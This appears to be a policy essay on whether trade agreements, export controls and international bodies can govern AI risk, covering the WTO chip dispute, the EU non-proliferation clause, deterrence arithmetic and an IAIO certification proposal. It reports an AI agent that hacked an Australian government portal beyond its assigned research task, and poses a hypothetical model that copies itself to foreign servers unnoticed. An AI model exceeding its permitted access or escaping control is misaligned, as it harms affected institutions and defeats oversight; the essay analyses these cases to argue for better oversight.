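The dispute most closely related to AI began on 12 December 2022, when China requested consultations at the WTO over American export controls on advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. The United States had greatly expanded these controls two months earlier. They also cover some products made abroad with American technology, and they restrict sales to companies on the Entity List, a US government blacklist.

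According to USTR's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, China relies mainly on two GATT rules. The first is most-favoured-nation treatment, which China invokes on the ground that the controls treat it worse than other countries. The second is Article XI, which generally bans export restrictions other than duties and taxes. China also cites the WTO's agreements on services, investment and intellectual property. The United States replied that the WTO was not the appropriate forum, according to Inquirer's *China starts WTO dispute against U.S. chip export curbs*.

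WTO rules allow a complainant to request a panel after 60 days of consultations. By April 2026, more than three years later, China had not requested one, and USTR lists the case as pending. China has instead expanded the complaint several times, most recently in January 2025, after the United States tightened the controls again.

Jaffe thinks a panel case would be close. The United States would struggle to prove an emergency after its defeats in 2022. Its stronger argument would be that the controls concern goods supplied to a military establishment. No panel has applied that condition yet, but Jaffe draws on a test by the legal scholar Kentaro Ikeda, based on how likely the item is to reach an army, how sensitive its military uses are, and whether military tension exists between the countries. Reuters reported in 2024 that the Chinese military had obtained Nvidia chips despite the controls,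 which helps the American case even for chips designed for commercial use.

China's best reply is that the American law behind the controls lists preserving the country's leadership in science and technology among its aims. The 2019 panel warned governments not to relabel trade interests as security interests, so the United States could lose if a panel thought that the controls mostly protected American companies' lead.

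Kim (2025) reads the exception more narrowly than Jaffe, limiting it to war or a complete severance of diplomatic, trade and political relations. On this reading, the CHIPS Act, a 2022 American law that subsidises chip factories, would not qualify. Kim's reading seems stricter than the case law, since the 2019 panel's definition of an emergency also included "heightened tension or crisis". It also does not settle how a panel would apply the separate condition on military supplies, which matters more for export controls.

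China may have good reasons for not pressing the case. The United States could block a ruling in China's favour by appealing to the WTO's defunct Appellate Body, as it did over steel, and if China lost, the panel would have approved the controls. A strict reading of the exception could also restrict China's own export controls, which have so far given it more leverage than the complaint. In December 2024 it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which have military and high-technology uses. In November 2025 the two governments settled part of the conflict by bargaining, without a ruling. The United States agreed to suspend for a year a rule that extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones, and in return China agreed to ease controls on critical minerals.

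### The EU's non-proliferation clause

The EU has tried to use its agreements against weapons more directly. In November 2003, during the Iraq war, its member governments decided that future agreements with other countries should include a clause on weapons of mass destruction. The policy applied to "mixed" agreements, which cover matters partly under the EU's authority and partly under its members' (Grip, 2009, *The EU Non-Proliferation Clause*).

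The standard clause contains three commitments. The parties promise "full compliance with and national implementation of their existing obligations" under disarmament and non-proliferation treaties. They also agree to take steps towards joining other such treaties and to set up effective export controls, including checks on the final use of dual-use technology, which has both civil and military applications.

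The first part is always an "essential element" of the agreement, and the other two may be too, depending on the partner. A British minister told the House of Lords in 2003 that a breach of an essential element would lead to intensified talks and could eventually lead to suspension of the whole agreement. The EU's main treaty with African, Caribbean and Pacific states required consultations first and entitled the EU to the information it needed to examine the case. In urgent cases, the EU could act at once.

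On paper this is a much heavier penalty than the usual suspension of equivalent trade benefits. It is also less precise, because no independent panel has to find a breach and the partner cannot know in advance what it would lose.

Grip (2014) reviewed the clause's first ten years in *The European Union's Weapons of Mass Destruction Non-Proliferation Clause*, written for a consortium of European think tanks, and found that even friendly governments resisted it. South Korea had joined all the main non-proliferation treaties, but it insisted on a separate trade agreement and put the clause in a parallel political one. It also secured the removal of the words on controlling goods in transit. Canada's trade agreement likewise left the clause to a second treaty, which proved difficult to negotiate. (The treaty Canada signed in 2016 does include the clause, and makes a particularly serious breach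 possible grounds for ending the trade agreement.) Some partners asked why they should accept binding duties on export controls when the international arrangements behind them were voluntary.

Countries with weapons programmes mostly escaped the clause:

- **India** refused any political conditions, and the EU accepted this.
- **Syria** objected to the duty to join more treaties. The final text made only its existing obligations and Security Council resolutions essential, and the agreement never entered into force.
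- **Iran** was the country the EU had in mind when it drafted the clause. Talks on a trade agreement stalled over its nuclear programme, so the clause never applied.
- **Pakistan** ratified a cooperation agreement with the EU in April 2004 that did not mention non-proliferation. Only months earlier, the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan had confessed to his part in a network that spread nuclear weapons technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.
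- **Israel** obtained new trade and research benefits after 2003 without accepting the clause.

Grip describes no case in which the EU suspended an agreement because of the clause, and the EU does not appear to have done so since. It did suspend cooperation with Syria in 2011, but because the government was violently suppressing its opponents.

Grip concluded that the clause's value had been "very limited". The clause only works if the EU already has an agreement with the country concerned, and the EU rarely has close ties with a state that is openly breaking its weapons commitments. With countries such as India and Israel, the EU cared more about trade and science. EU diplomats said the clause had at least raised awareness of non-proliferation, but were reluctant to say it had ever led to a joint project.

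*The WMD Non-proliferation Clause in EU Trade Agreements* reaches a more favourable conclusion, finding that the clause improved partners' non-proliferation behaviour in bilateral trade agreements, though not in regional ones. The two assessments can both be right, since a clause could lead a willing partner to tighten its export laws but have no effect on countries that want weapons. The clause may also not have caused the improvement, because the governments that sign may be those that already planned to improve, a problem Spilker and Böhmelt identified in human-rights clauses.

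The clause is a possible model for dealing with weaponised AI in trade treaties, though they could add little at present. If a government used AI to design a biological weapon, it would already break the Biological Weapons Convention, so the existing clause would apply. But the clause enforces commitments that countries have made elsewhere, and no general treaty bans AI cyberattacks or autonomous weapons, so an AI version would need such a treaty first. Countries without advanced military AI would probably accept that version and those with it would probably refuse, repeating the pattern of the last twenty years.

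### Why the threat of trade penalties deters poorly

A government that is considering an AI weapon will compare what it expects to gain with the penalty it expects to pay. A trade penalty deters it only if

p × L > G

where p is the probability that it suffers the penalty, L is the trade it would lose, and G is the value it places on the weapon. Suppose that the penalty is worth $20 billion, and that other governments have a 50 per cent chance of detecting the attack, a 50 per cent chance of proving who did it, and a 50 per cent chance of then agreeing to act. The expected penalty is

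0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × $20 billion = $2.5 billion

which is not much compared with an advantage in a war. The numbers are invented, but each part of the formula causes difficulties for weaponised AI.

**Detection.** Military programmes are secret, and trade treaties help keep them secret by letting governments withhold security information. Even large programmes banned by treaty can stay hidden for years. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed more than 50,000 people on biological weapons while the country belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention. Western governments learned its full extent only after two senior scientists defected, in 1989 and 1992. A team working on AI cyberattacks could be far smaller and use an ordinary data centre.

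It can be hard to prove who was behind an attack, because attackers can work through computers in other countries or hire criminals. The victim state's best evidence may come from intercepted messages or informants, which it will not want to reveal to a trade panel. The security exception allows it to keep that evidence secret, but then it may be unable to prove its case. A similar problem has arisen with chemical weapons. The United States determined that Russian forces had used them in Ukraine, but the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons considered the evidence "insufficiently substantiated" and had not opened an official inspection by 2024.

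AI models can be dual-use. A model that finds flaws in a bank's software can help the bank repair them or help an army exploit them. A trade rule that restricted the model would hurt the bank, but the army could easily evade a rule that exempted civil uses. Nuclear materials are easier to regulate because far fewer businesses need them.

A terrorist group or criminal gang has no tariff concessions to lose, so L is zero. A treaty can only put pressure on the state where the group operates, and that state may be unable to control the group. After the discovery of Khan's network, the Security Council used Resolution 1540 to require every state to control dual-use technology and secure its borders, rather than relying on trade penalties.

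In a war, a government that believes its survival is at stake will value G very highly. Other countries' sanctions on Russia from 2014 did not prevent its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The sanctions may have been too weak, and nobody knows what Russia would have done without them, but its government evidently accepted the losses. Enemies are also unlikely to share an FTA that could be used against either of them.

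Another difficulty is that the ordinary trade penalty is limited to the value of lost trade. An AI attack that shut down another country's hospitals could kill many people without reducing anyone's exports, and it might not break any rule in an FTA.

Trade pressure outside these treaties can be much stronger. Under the security exception, the victim of an attack could cut off most trade without waiting for a panel. United Nations sanctions helped bring Iran to the negotiations that produced the nuclear deal of 2015. But many countries applied those sanctions together, and international inspectors had supplied evidence of what Iran was doing, whereas a complaint under an FTA offers neither joint pressure nor inspections.

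### What arms agreements use instead

Arms agreements put much more effort into finding out what governments are doing. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, studied five sets of arrangements for lessons that might apply to AI:

| Arrangement | How members check compliance | Response to a breach | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | International inspections of nuclear facilities | Report to the UN Security Council, which can order sanctions | An opposition group exposed Iran's secret sites in 2002, before inspectors did |
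| US–Russian START treaties | Mutual inspections, satellites and data exchange | Talks in a joint commission | Russia stopped inspections in August 2022 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Routine and short-notice international inspections | Loss of membership rights, collective measures or referral to the Security Council | Syria went on using chemical weapons after joining in 2013 |
| Wassenaar Arrangement on exports of arms and dual-use technology | Members exchange information about exports | No formal penalty | Russia blocked updates to the control lists |
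| Biological Weapons Convention | Members report on themselves | Consultation | The Soviet programme |

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the strongest inspection power of the five. Any member can request a "challenge inspection" of another, which can begin within 12 hours of notice. The accused state cannot refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the executive council can stop the inspection. By contrast, a USMCA panel receives its case after months of consultations and can only ask for documents. However, no member of the Convention is known to have requested a challenge inspection, perhaps because accusing another state so openly damages diplomatic relations.

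Wasil and colleagues conclude that verification is essential, and their comparison supports this, since the largest violation went undetected under the agreement that had no inspections. But inspections depend on political goodwill. Russia ended inspections under New START, citing Western support for Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. An agreement between the United States and China on military AI could break down in the same way during a crisis over Taiwan.

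These agreements are no better than trade treaties at punishing a powerful violator. The IAEA and the chemical weapons inspectors can refer a serious case to the Security Council, but any of the five permanent members can veto action, as Russia did to protect Syria. Inspections provide earlier warning and evidence that other governments trust, so a state can respond before a weapon is ready. In the formula, they raise p and have little effect on L.

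An AI agreement could borrow several of these methods. Wasil and colleagues suggest on-site and challenge inspections, continuous monitoring, and chips that alert an international authority when they detect unauthorised code. Under START I, American and Russian inspectors stayed at certain missile plants around the clock and checked vehicles large enough to carry a missile. Inspectors could similarly watch a large data centre while it trained a model.

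Inspectors would have more trouble after training ended. Moving a missile takes a truck, but someone can copy a model's weights onto a few storage drives and run the model elsewhere. Inspectors who see the weights could also leak them. The United States rejected an inspection system for biological weapons in 2001 partly because it feared inspections would expose its companies' secrets, and partly because it thought a violator could still hide its work in undeclared laboratories. Both objections would also apply to AI inspections.

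Trade and arms agreements do both use rewards. The IAEA helps members with peaceful nuclear energy, much as an FTA offers market access. For AI, the equivalent might be access to computing power or safe models in exchange for inspections. This could attract countries that want help with civil AI, but would matter less to a government that already has its own.

### Export controls and supply chains

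The best argument for trade tools is that they can delay an attacker who cannot be deterred. Strategists distinguish deterrence by punishment, which threatens consequences after an attack, from denial, which keeps an adversary from getting what it needs. Export controls work by denial, so they act before any harm occurs. A government can block the sale of a chip without proving that the buyer has attacked anyone, and this works against terrorist groups as well as states.

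AI is in some ways well suited to this approach. Training a frontier model takes large numbers of advanced chips, and few companies can make the chips or the machines that produce them, so cooperation among a handful of supplier countries can achieve a lot. According to Taipei Times (2023), in April 2023 China asked the United States, Japan and the Netherlands at the WTO to confirm a reported agreement to restrict chip exports, and demanded that they notify the WTO of it. Trade agreements can extend such cooperation to countries that assemble or resell the equipment, as the export-control clauses in the recent American deals with Malaysia and Indonesia are meant to do. The third part of the EU's clause has a similar purpose.

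Small groups of countries may control chip exports better than large ones. The Wassenaar Arrangement decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision, and it has no procedure for expelling a member. After Russia, a member, invaded Ukraine, the other members had to coordinate new controls outside the arrangement. A trade agreement among a few supplier countries would avoid this veto and could require each of them to check who ends up using the chips.

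Some goods get past export controls, however, as the Nvidia chips in Chinese military hands show. Controls can also move production to places where the government that imposed them has less influence. Ryo Makioka and Hongyong Zhang, whose study Jaffe cites, examined Japan's 2019 restrictions on chemicals that South Korea used to make chips. Trade in those chemicals between the two countries fell sharply, but both traded more with the United States, and South Korea exported more chipmaking equipment to China. The economists thought some South Korean firms had moved part of their production to China. If chip controls have the same effect, they may delay a rival for some years while giving it a stronger reason to build its own industry.

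They also restrain only the buyers. The United States already has the chips and models to build AI weapons, and a supplier group that depends on American technology is unlikely to withhold it from Washington. For smaller states and private attackers, the weak point is software. Customs officers can stop chips at a port, but once a developer publishes a capable model's weights, anyone can download them and adapt them for an attack with much less hardware than the original training required.

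## Frontier models that escape control: a hypothetical breach taken through trade dispute settlement

On 19 June 2026, an AI agent run by the American company OpenAI broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, and nobody had told it to attack anything. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it hacked another agency's portal and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

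OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent read patient records or other personal information, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects "minor", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). But the agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards of a public model, and it broke into a foreign government's system without OpenAI noticing. A more capable model could break into the systems of a hospital or a power grid in the same way.

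### Eighty-three days without notice

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, the company emailed Services Australia, which is responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the message about 36 hours later. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and its handling of the response.

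The Australia–United States Free Trade Agreement, in force since 2005, did not require anyone to warn Australia about the breach, so American officials could have stayed silent even if they had known about it in June. The agreement has no article on AI, and its chapter on electronic commerce deals with customs duties, digital products, electronic signatures, consumer protection and paperless trading.

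Australia could not have brought a case either, because the agreement's dispute procedure covers measures taken by the other government, not experiments inside a private company. A newer AI article would have made little difference, since a government can keep commitments like those between Australia and Singapore without reporting an accident.

The agreement's age has one advantage, which is that it predates source-code clauses and so leaves Australia fairly free to inspect American models under its own laws. The government plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027, with a regulator that could penalise companies for refusing independent checks or failing to report incidents quickly. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found OpenAI's initial disclosure inadequate and recommended that the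 government consider mandatory reporting with deadlines. It also advised the government to encourage frontier companies to do research in Australia, to gain more leverage over them.

It is unclear how far the new law would reach. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), relaying the Guardian's coverage, reports that Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether the June breach would have violated the law.

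### A hypothetical breach

No trade agreement requires safety tests for frontier models, so the following example is invented. Countries A and B have an FTA that requires each to ensure that developers on its territory complete safety tests before any training run above a set size. The tests cover the developer's security and the behaviour of smaller versions of the model. Disputes follow the USMCA's timetable, and every stage takes the full time allowed. A developer in country A, racing a competitor, skips the tests, and A's regulator does nothing.

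| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 4 January 2027 | The developer starts the training run |
| April 2027 | Training ends, and staff begin to use the model inside the company |
| June 2027 | The model copies itself to rented servers in a third country, and nobody notices |
| September 2027 | An employee tells country B's regulator about the missing tests |
| 10 January 2028 | B has checked the story and requests consultations |
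| 25 March 2028 | The talks fail, and B requests a panel |
| 21 October 2028 | The panel issues its final report, in favour of B |
| 5 December 2028 | B may suspend concessions |

The penalty comes 23 months after the breach. By then the developer has used the model for about 20 months, and the copy has been running abroad for 18.

This calendar is optimistic because it depends on an employee willing to talk and a panel that keeps to its deadlines. In the dispute over genetically modified corn, more than eighteen months passed between the American request for consultations and the final report. At that pace, B could not retaliate until about September 2029.

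Country A can also escape the penalty by making the developer complete the tests in November 2028. It would then be complying with the treaty again, and Country B would have no continuing breach to retaliate against. But the tests were supposed to help decide whether to train the model, a decision the developer made almost two years earlier.

A may not even have broken the treaty. The agreement binds governments, so B has to show that A failed in its duty, which is harder than showing that a company skipped a test. The labour chapters of American trade agreements generally forbid a government to fail to enforce its labour laws through a "sustained or recurring" course of action or inaction. If negotiators copied that wording for AI, a single untested training run might not count as a breach, even if it produced a model that could do enormous damage.

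### Five days instead of eleven months

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a government ten days to answer another's request for clarification. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) proposed a draft treaty that allows only five days, and thought even that might be too long. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation, and think that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would plausibly lead to human extinction if companies built it with anything like current methods.

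Under the draft, the accused government must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation doesn't settle it, an executive council can call for an inspection, and the government must let inspectors in within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search vehicles that leave it. If B had complained under these rules on 10 September 2027 and the council had acted at once, inspectors could have been at the data centre about a week later. Under the trade agreement, B is still four months away from requesting consultations at that point.

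The draft would also give governments a chance to catch the run much earlier. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Governments would have to move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored facilities. Inspectors might therefore notice an illegal run in January 2027, while they could still stop it.

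The draft treaty's executive council would have to approve each inspection by consensus. Its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own data centres. On this point the draft is weaker than the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which no single member can block an inspection. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would sacrifice some beneficial uses of AI and that governments do not yet have the political will for it.

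Trade negotiators could copy the five-day deadline into an FTA, but this would achieve little. A quick answer is useful only if somebody can check it and halt the training, and a trade panel cannot do either.

The parties to an FTA would also struggle to keep its definition of a "large training run" up to date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years, roughly the time between the breach and the penalty in the hypothetical, developers could train an equally capable model with a ninth of the computing, perhaps below the size at which the treaty requires tests. The draft lets a technical body revise such definitions, subject to the council's veto. The parties to an FTA usually have to negotiate an amendment and take it through their domestic procedures, unless they have put the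 threshold in an annex that a committee can change.

### Whether the penalty would deter

A developer that beats its competitors to a powerful model might gain $20 billion. Suppose that country A's government counts this gain as its own and has to decide whether to enforce the tests. The threat of a trade penalty changes its decision only if

p × L ÷ (1 + r)^D > G

This is the condition for deterring a deliberate attack, with a delay added: p is again the chance of a penalty, L the trade lost and G the gain. D is the number of years before the penalty arrives, and r is the rate at which A discounts future losses. If B can prove $1 billion of harm to its trade, the chance of a penalty is 50 per cent, the delay is two years and the discount rate is 5 per cent, the expected penalty is

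0.5 × $1 billion ÷ 1.05² = $0.45 billion

The gain is 44 times as large, so A lets the developer go ahead. Better enforcement would not change this:

| Assumption | Expected penalty |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent chance, two years' delay | $0.45 billion |
| Certain penalty, two years' delay | $0.91 billion |
| Certain penalty, no delay | $1 billion |
| 50 per cent chance, $1 billion every year for ever, starting after two years | $9.5 billion |

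The main constraint is therefore the cap on retaliation, which trade agreements tie to lost trade. With the same odds and delay, deterring the breach would take a penalty of about $44 billion. Discounting for the delay reduces the penalty's value by only about a tenth, so the delay is dangerous mainly because the model exists in the meantime.

Whether trade penalties deter a developer from skipping tests depends on how much it would gain by skipping them. If the tests only cost money and no competitor was close behind, skipping them might be worth $100 million, and an expected penalty of $450 million could plausibly discourage it. Trade penalties fail when the developer or its government thinks it is in a race for something very valuable, which is also when people are most tempted to skip tests.

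The calculation also makes the treaty look more effective than it is, because it treats A and the developer as one party. The developer receives the gain, while the penalty is higher tariffs that may fall on A's farmers or car makers. Unless A fines the developer to pass on the cost, the developer has nothing to lose from the dispute. Even a domestic fine may not be enough. Bot Mutiny reports that, after the Medicare breach, the AI researcher Toby Walsh said AI companies are so wealthy that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough" and called for criminal liability for the people who run them. A trade agreement could oblige governments to adopt such a law, but a trade dispute panel could not convict anyone under it.

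### Models that never go on sale

Trade agreements mostly cover goods and services that cross borders. Nobody exports or imports a model that only its developer's staff use. In the hypothetical, country B would have no lost sales to claim, so the $1 billion in the calculation could fall to zero.

A developer may keep its most capable model for its own staff because it is still testing the model or thinks it too dangerous to sell. Trade law would then apply less to that model than to the ones the developer sells, even though that model could do the most harm.

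Keeping a model off the market also does not prevent it from reaching systems abroad. The Medicare agent was internal, and OpenAI says its models reached the Australian websites during training and evaluation. An Australian import ban on OpenAI's products would not have stopped the agent, because OpenAI was not selling it to anyone.

A lawyer for country B could reply that internal models do affect trade. A company that uses one to write its software can offer better products abroad, and skipping safety tests gives it an unfair advantage over competitors that run them, much as breaking labour law does. If the treaty presumed an effect on trade, as the USMCA does for labour violations, B could probably get its complaint before a panel. B would still need to estimate its companies' lost sales, and that estimate would not depend on how dangerous the model is.

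### Evidence and repair

The 50 per cent chance in the calculation is probably too high. OpenAI needed 54 days to find the Medicare breach in its own records. A foreign government has no access to those records and may not know that a training run took place. PM&C's review notes that AI developers have the clearest view of what their models can do and how they behave.

A trade panel would not help much, because country A could refuse to hand over the developer's training records. Country B would then have to rely on insiders for evidence. The draft superintelligence treaty would forbid retaliation against whistleblowers and offer them asylum. Without similar protection, an engineer who takes evidence to a foreign trade ministry risks prosecution at home.

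Trade law also assumes that a government can repair a breach by changing its behaviour. This is reasonable for a tariff, which a government can lower. But if a model has copied itself to servers in a third country, the copy will keep running even if A complies fully with the ruling. The third country may not be a party to the agreement, and may not know that it has the model. Scher and colleagues want to stop dangerous training before it happens partly for this reason. They expect that once such a model exists, governments would need more invasive measures, because they would have to control how people use it as well as how they train new ones.

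Country B's one quick option would be to invoke the security exception and block the developer's services without waiting for a panel. This would keep B's hospitals from relying on an untested model, but it would not affect the escaped copy or stop the developer from training another model.

### Incident notification and shared tests

Supporters of trade agreements might accept all this but argue that it overlooks what the agreements do well. An FTA could require governments to warn each other about serious incidents and to agree on how developers test their models, neither of which depends on a penalty large enough to deter a race.

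WTO members already notify one another of new product regulations, and must do so immediately if they skip the usual procedure because of an urgent health problem. These notices cover only rules, so a government that announces a new regulation on AI agents has no duty to report that one of its companies has lost control of an agent.

The Medicare breach gives a rough idea of what a real duty to notify would achieve. A clause could give a developer three days after discovering an incident to tell its own government, which would then have one day to tell a named official in the affected country. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, so under this clause Australia would have known by 16 August, 25 days before the actual email. That email took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, a delay the named official would have prevented by passing the message on at once. The clause would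 not have shortened the 54 days OpenAI took to discover what its agent had done.

A month's warning is valuable because other attackers could have used the same flaw in the portal. The clause would also help Australia get reports from foreign developers that its own law cannot easily reach. Australia can fine OpenAI because the company does business there, but it would have trouble fining a developer with no Australian customers or offices. A treaty would make that developer's own government collect the report.

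Enforcement would be weak because a late warning rarely causes a measurable loss of trade. Governments might comply anyway, because each wants warnings from the others. Companies are a bigger worry because they have the strongest reason to hide the most embarrassing incidents.

Shared testing standards would improve the incentives a little. If both countries accept the same test, testing costs the developer less, so the gain from skipping it (G) falls. A common format for test reports also makes a missing report easier to spot, which raises p. These changes would not be nearly enough to close the gap between $20 billion and $0.45 billion. The standard would also have to apply before training or internal use. Product standards normally apply when a company wants to sell something, so they would not have covered the Medicare agent or the model in the hypothetical.

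A government could include both measures in an FTA, but it does not need one to adopt them. The AI memorandum between Australia and Singapore already covers technical exchanges on safety. The United States and China are unlikely to sign an FTA with each other, but they agreed in 2026 to share warnings.

### AI safety in the US–China talks of 2026

President Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping discussed AI safety and trade at the same meetings. At their Washington summit in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. They also extended their trade truce by two months and kept working on plans to lower tariffs on roughly $30 billion of goods. A new Board of Trade for selected trade issues began work the same week.

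On 10 November, before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and had agreed on a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

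AI safety therefore came up at the summits where the two countries negotiated over trade, but nothing public suggests that it became part of the trade bargain. It has a dialogue separate from the Board of Trade, and neither government has announced a tariff cut that depends on a promise about AI. The negotiators may still have linked the two subjects in private, since the Chinese statement after the September summit was only a page long and gave few details.

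The commitments are modest. Shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements did not explain who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert. Testing before release would not cover internal models. The alert channel could cover an agent like the one that broke into the Medicare portal, but only if the developer noticed the problem and told its government. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI. A president who values that lead highly is in the same position as country A's government in the hypothetical.

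Making the AI commitments part of the trade deal would have given each side something to withhold if the other broke them. But any dispute over soybeans or rare earths could then have disrupted the alert channel, much as the United States suspended its technology memorandum with Britain over trade barriers. If the channel had depended on the trade truce, it would also have come up for renewal after two months.

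## An international AI organisation backed by import restrictions

Governments could also write AI rules outside their trade agreements and use trade only to penalise countries that break them. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would set minimum safety standards and certify the countries that enforce them. Participating countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from an uncertified country.

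### Certifying countries instead of companies

The IAIO would check whether a government had put the standards into law and could reliably enforce them. National regulators would deal with the companies. In the version that Trager and colleagues sketch, regulators would issue licences for:

- training and releasing any model that takes more than a set amount of computing, such as 10²⁴ arithmetic operations;
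- companies that train large models;
- data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, which could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers.

A developer would have to describe its training methods, data and hardware to the regulator before creating the model. The licence would therefore apply even if the developer never sold the model, whereas most trade rules do not cover unsold models.

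Leaving oversight of companies to national regulators protects technical secrets, because international inspectors who examined the most advanced developers could learn how to build similar models and take that knowledge home. Small countries that lack specialists could ask the IAIO to monitor their companies. The weakness of this design is that the IAIO would depend on the honesty of regulators in the countries with the most to gain from lax rules.

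### Making enforcement automatic

In the basic version of the plan, each government decides for itself whether to restrict imports. A ban hurts the country that imposes it as well as its target, so each government would prefer others to act, and possibly none will.

Trager and colleagues suggest a stronger version, in which a country must write the import restrictions into its own law before the IAIO will certify it. Suppose country A stops supervising its developers and loses its certificate. Country B's car makers want to keep buying A's software, but B's law already blocks it. If B changed the law, it would lose its own certificate and its access to the other members' markets. B could avoid this only by persuading the other members to change the standard. Governments normally have to act together to impose a penalty, but this one would apply unless they acted together to stop it.

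*International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) presents this reversal as the main advantage of the stronger version. However, someone still has to withdraw A's certificate. Governments that would have argued about imposing a ban would instead argue about withdrawing the certificate on the IAIO's governing board, where A's allies might protect it. A member could also keep the ban in its law but tell customs officers to enforce it loosely.

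The incentive to join depends on how many others have joined. A country gains from joining if

s × V > C

where V is the yearly profit its companies could make from selling AI products abroad, s is the share of the foreign market that certified countries control, and C is the yearly cost of adopting the rules. Imagine that the founders control 25 per cent of the market, and that two other countries each have $10 billion of profit at stake. The rules would cost one of them $2 billion. It joins, because staying out would cost $2.5 billion. If its own market adds 10 percentage points, the second country now risks $3.5 billion, and it joins even if the rules cost it $3 billion.

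Trager and colleagues concede that the departure of a key state could start a cascade that weakens or ends the agreement. They also expect the stronger version to need more political will at the start. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a short summary, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest beginning with "just a few major players".

### Money laundering, aviation and shipping

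The IAIO is modelled on three existing organisations. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which governments founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and publishes lists of countries that fall short. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how governments supervise their airlines, and the International Maritime Organization (IMO) audits how they apply shipping rules. All three leave penalties to national authorities, which impose them by, for example, refusing landing rights to a country's airlines or detaining its ships in port.

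FATF's record is the most closely studied. Trager and colleagues cite FATF's own figures, which put compliance with its recommendations at 76 per cent of countries in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, attributed part of FATF's influence to the market. After FATF listed a country, international banks moved money elsewhere, and more governments passed laws against financing terrorism.

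Later work casts doubt on the banks' role. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020), in *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do*, set out to replicate the models behind this claim. The published version of their research, which used fuller data and newer statistical methods, found no significant link between listing and any of four measures of financial flows, including foreign investment and cross-border bank liabilities. Banks have many competing lists to consult and can buy detailed information about individual clients, so they learn little from a warning about a whole country. FATF has also asked its members to take countermeasures against only two countries still under its current system, Iran and North Korea.

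Governments changed their laws anyway, apparently because they believed a listing would hurt them. An AI organisation might benefit from the same belief. But a government that passes a law to avoid a listing may do little to enforce it, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can easily tell whether money laundering has fallen.

The aviation record looks better. The number of civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, the year of ICAO's founding, to 23 in 2019, although airlines carried thousands of times as many passengers. Better aircraft, radar and training must explain much of this. Still, exclusion is a credible threat in aviation, because an airline must land in a country to serve it. The US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines if their government does not meet ICAO standards. ICAO also helps governments to improve. After an audit of Kyrgyzstan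 in 2016 found a serious safety problem, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its officials.

The three organisations have another advantage over an IAIO because their members mostly agreed on what good practice was. Regulators knew how to inspect an aircraft engine, for example, while there is less agreement on how to test a frontier model.

### The Montreal Protocol

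The Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, used trade restrictions more directly. The main chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), common in refrigerators, aerosols and factories. Under the Protocol's trade rules (United Nations Environment Programme, *Article 4*), members had to ban imports of CFCs from non-members from 1990 and exports to them from 1993. Members later banned imports of some products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A non-member could avoid these bans if the members found that it complied with the rules and had reported its data.

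South Korea shows how the threat of import restrictions could work. In 1990 it produced about half the CFCs it used and could probably have become self-sufficient. But it had exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and manufacturers used CFCs to clean circuit boards. The Montreal Protocol allowed members to consider banning goods made with CFCs, which put Korea's sales to the United States and Europe at risk, and Korea joined in 1992.

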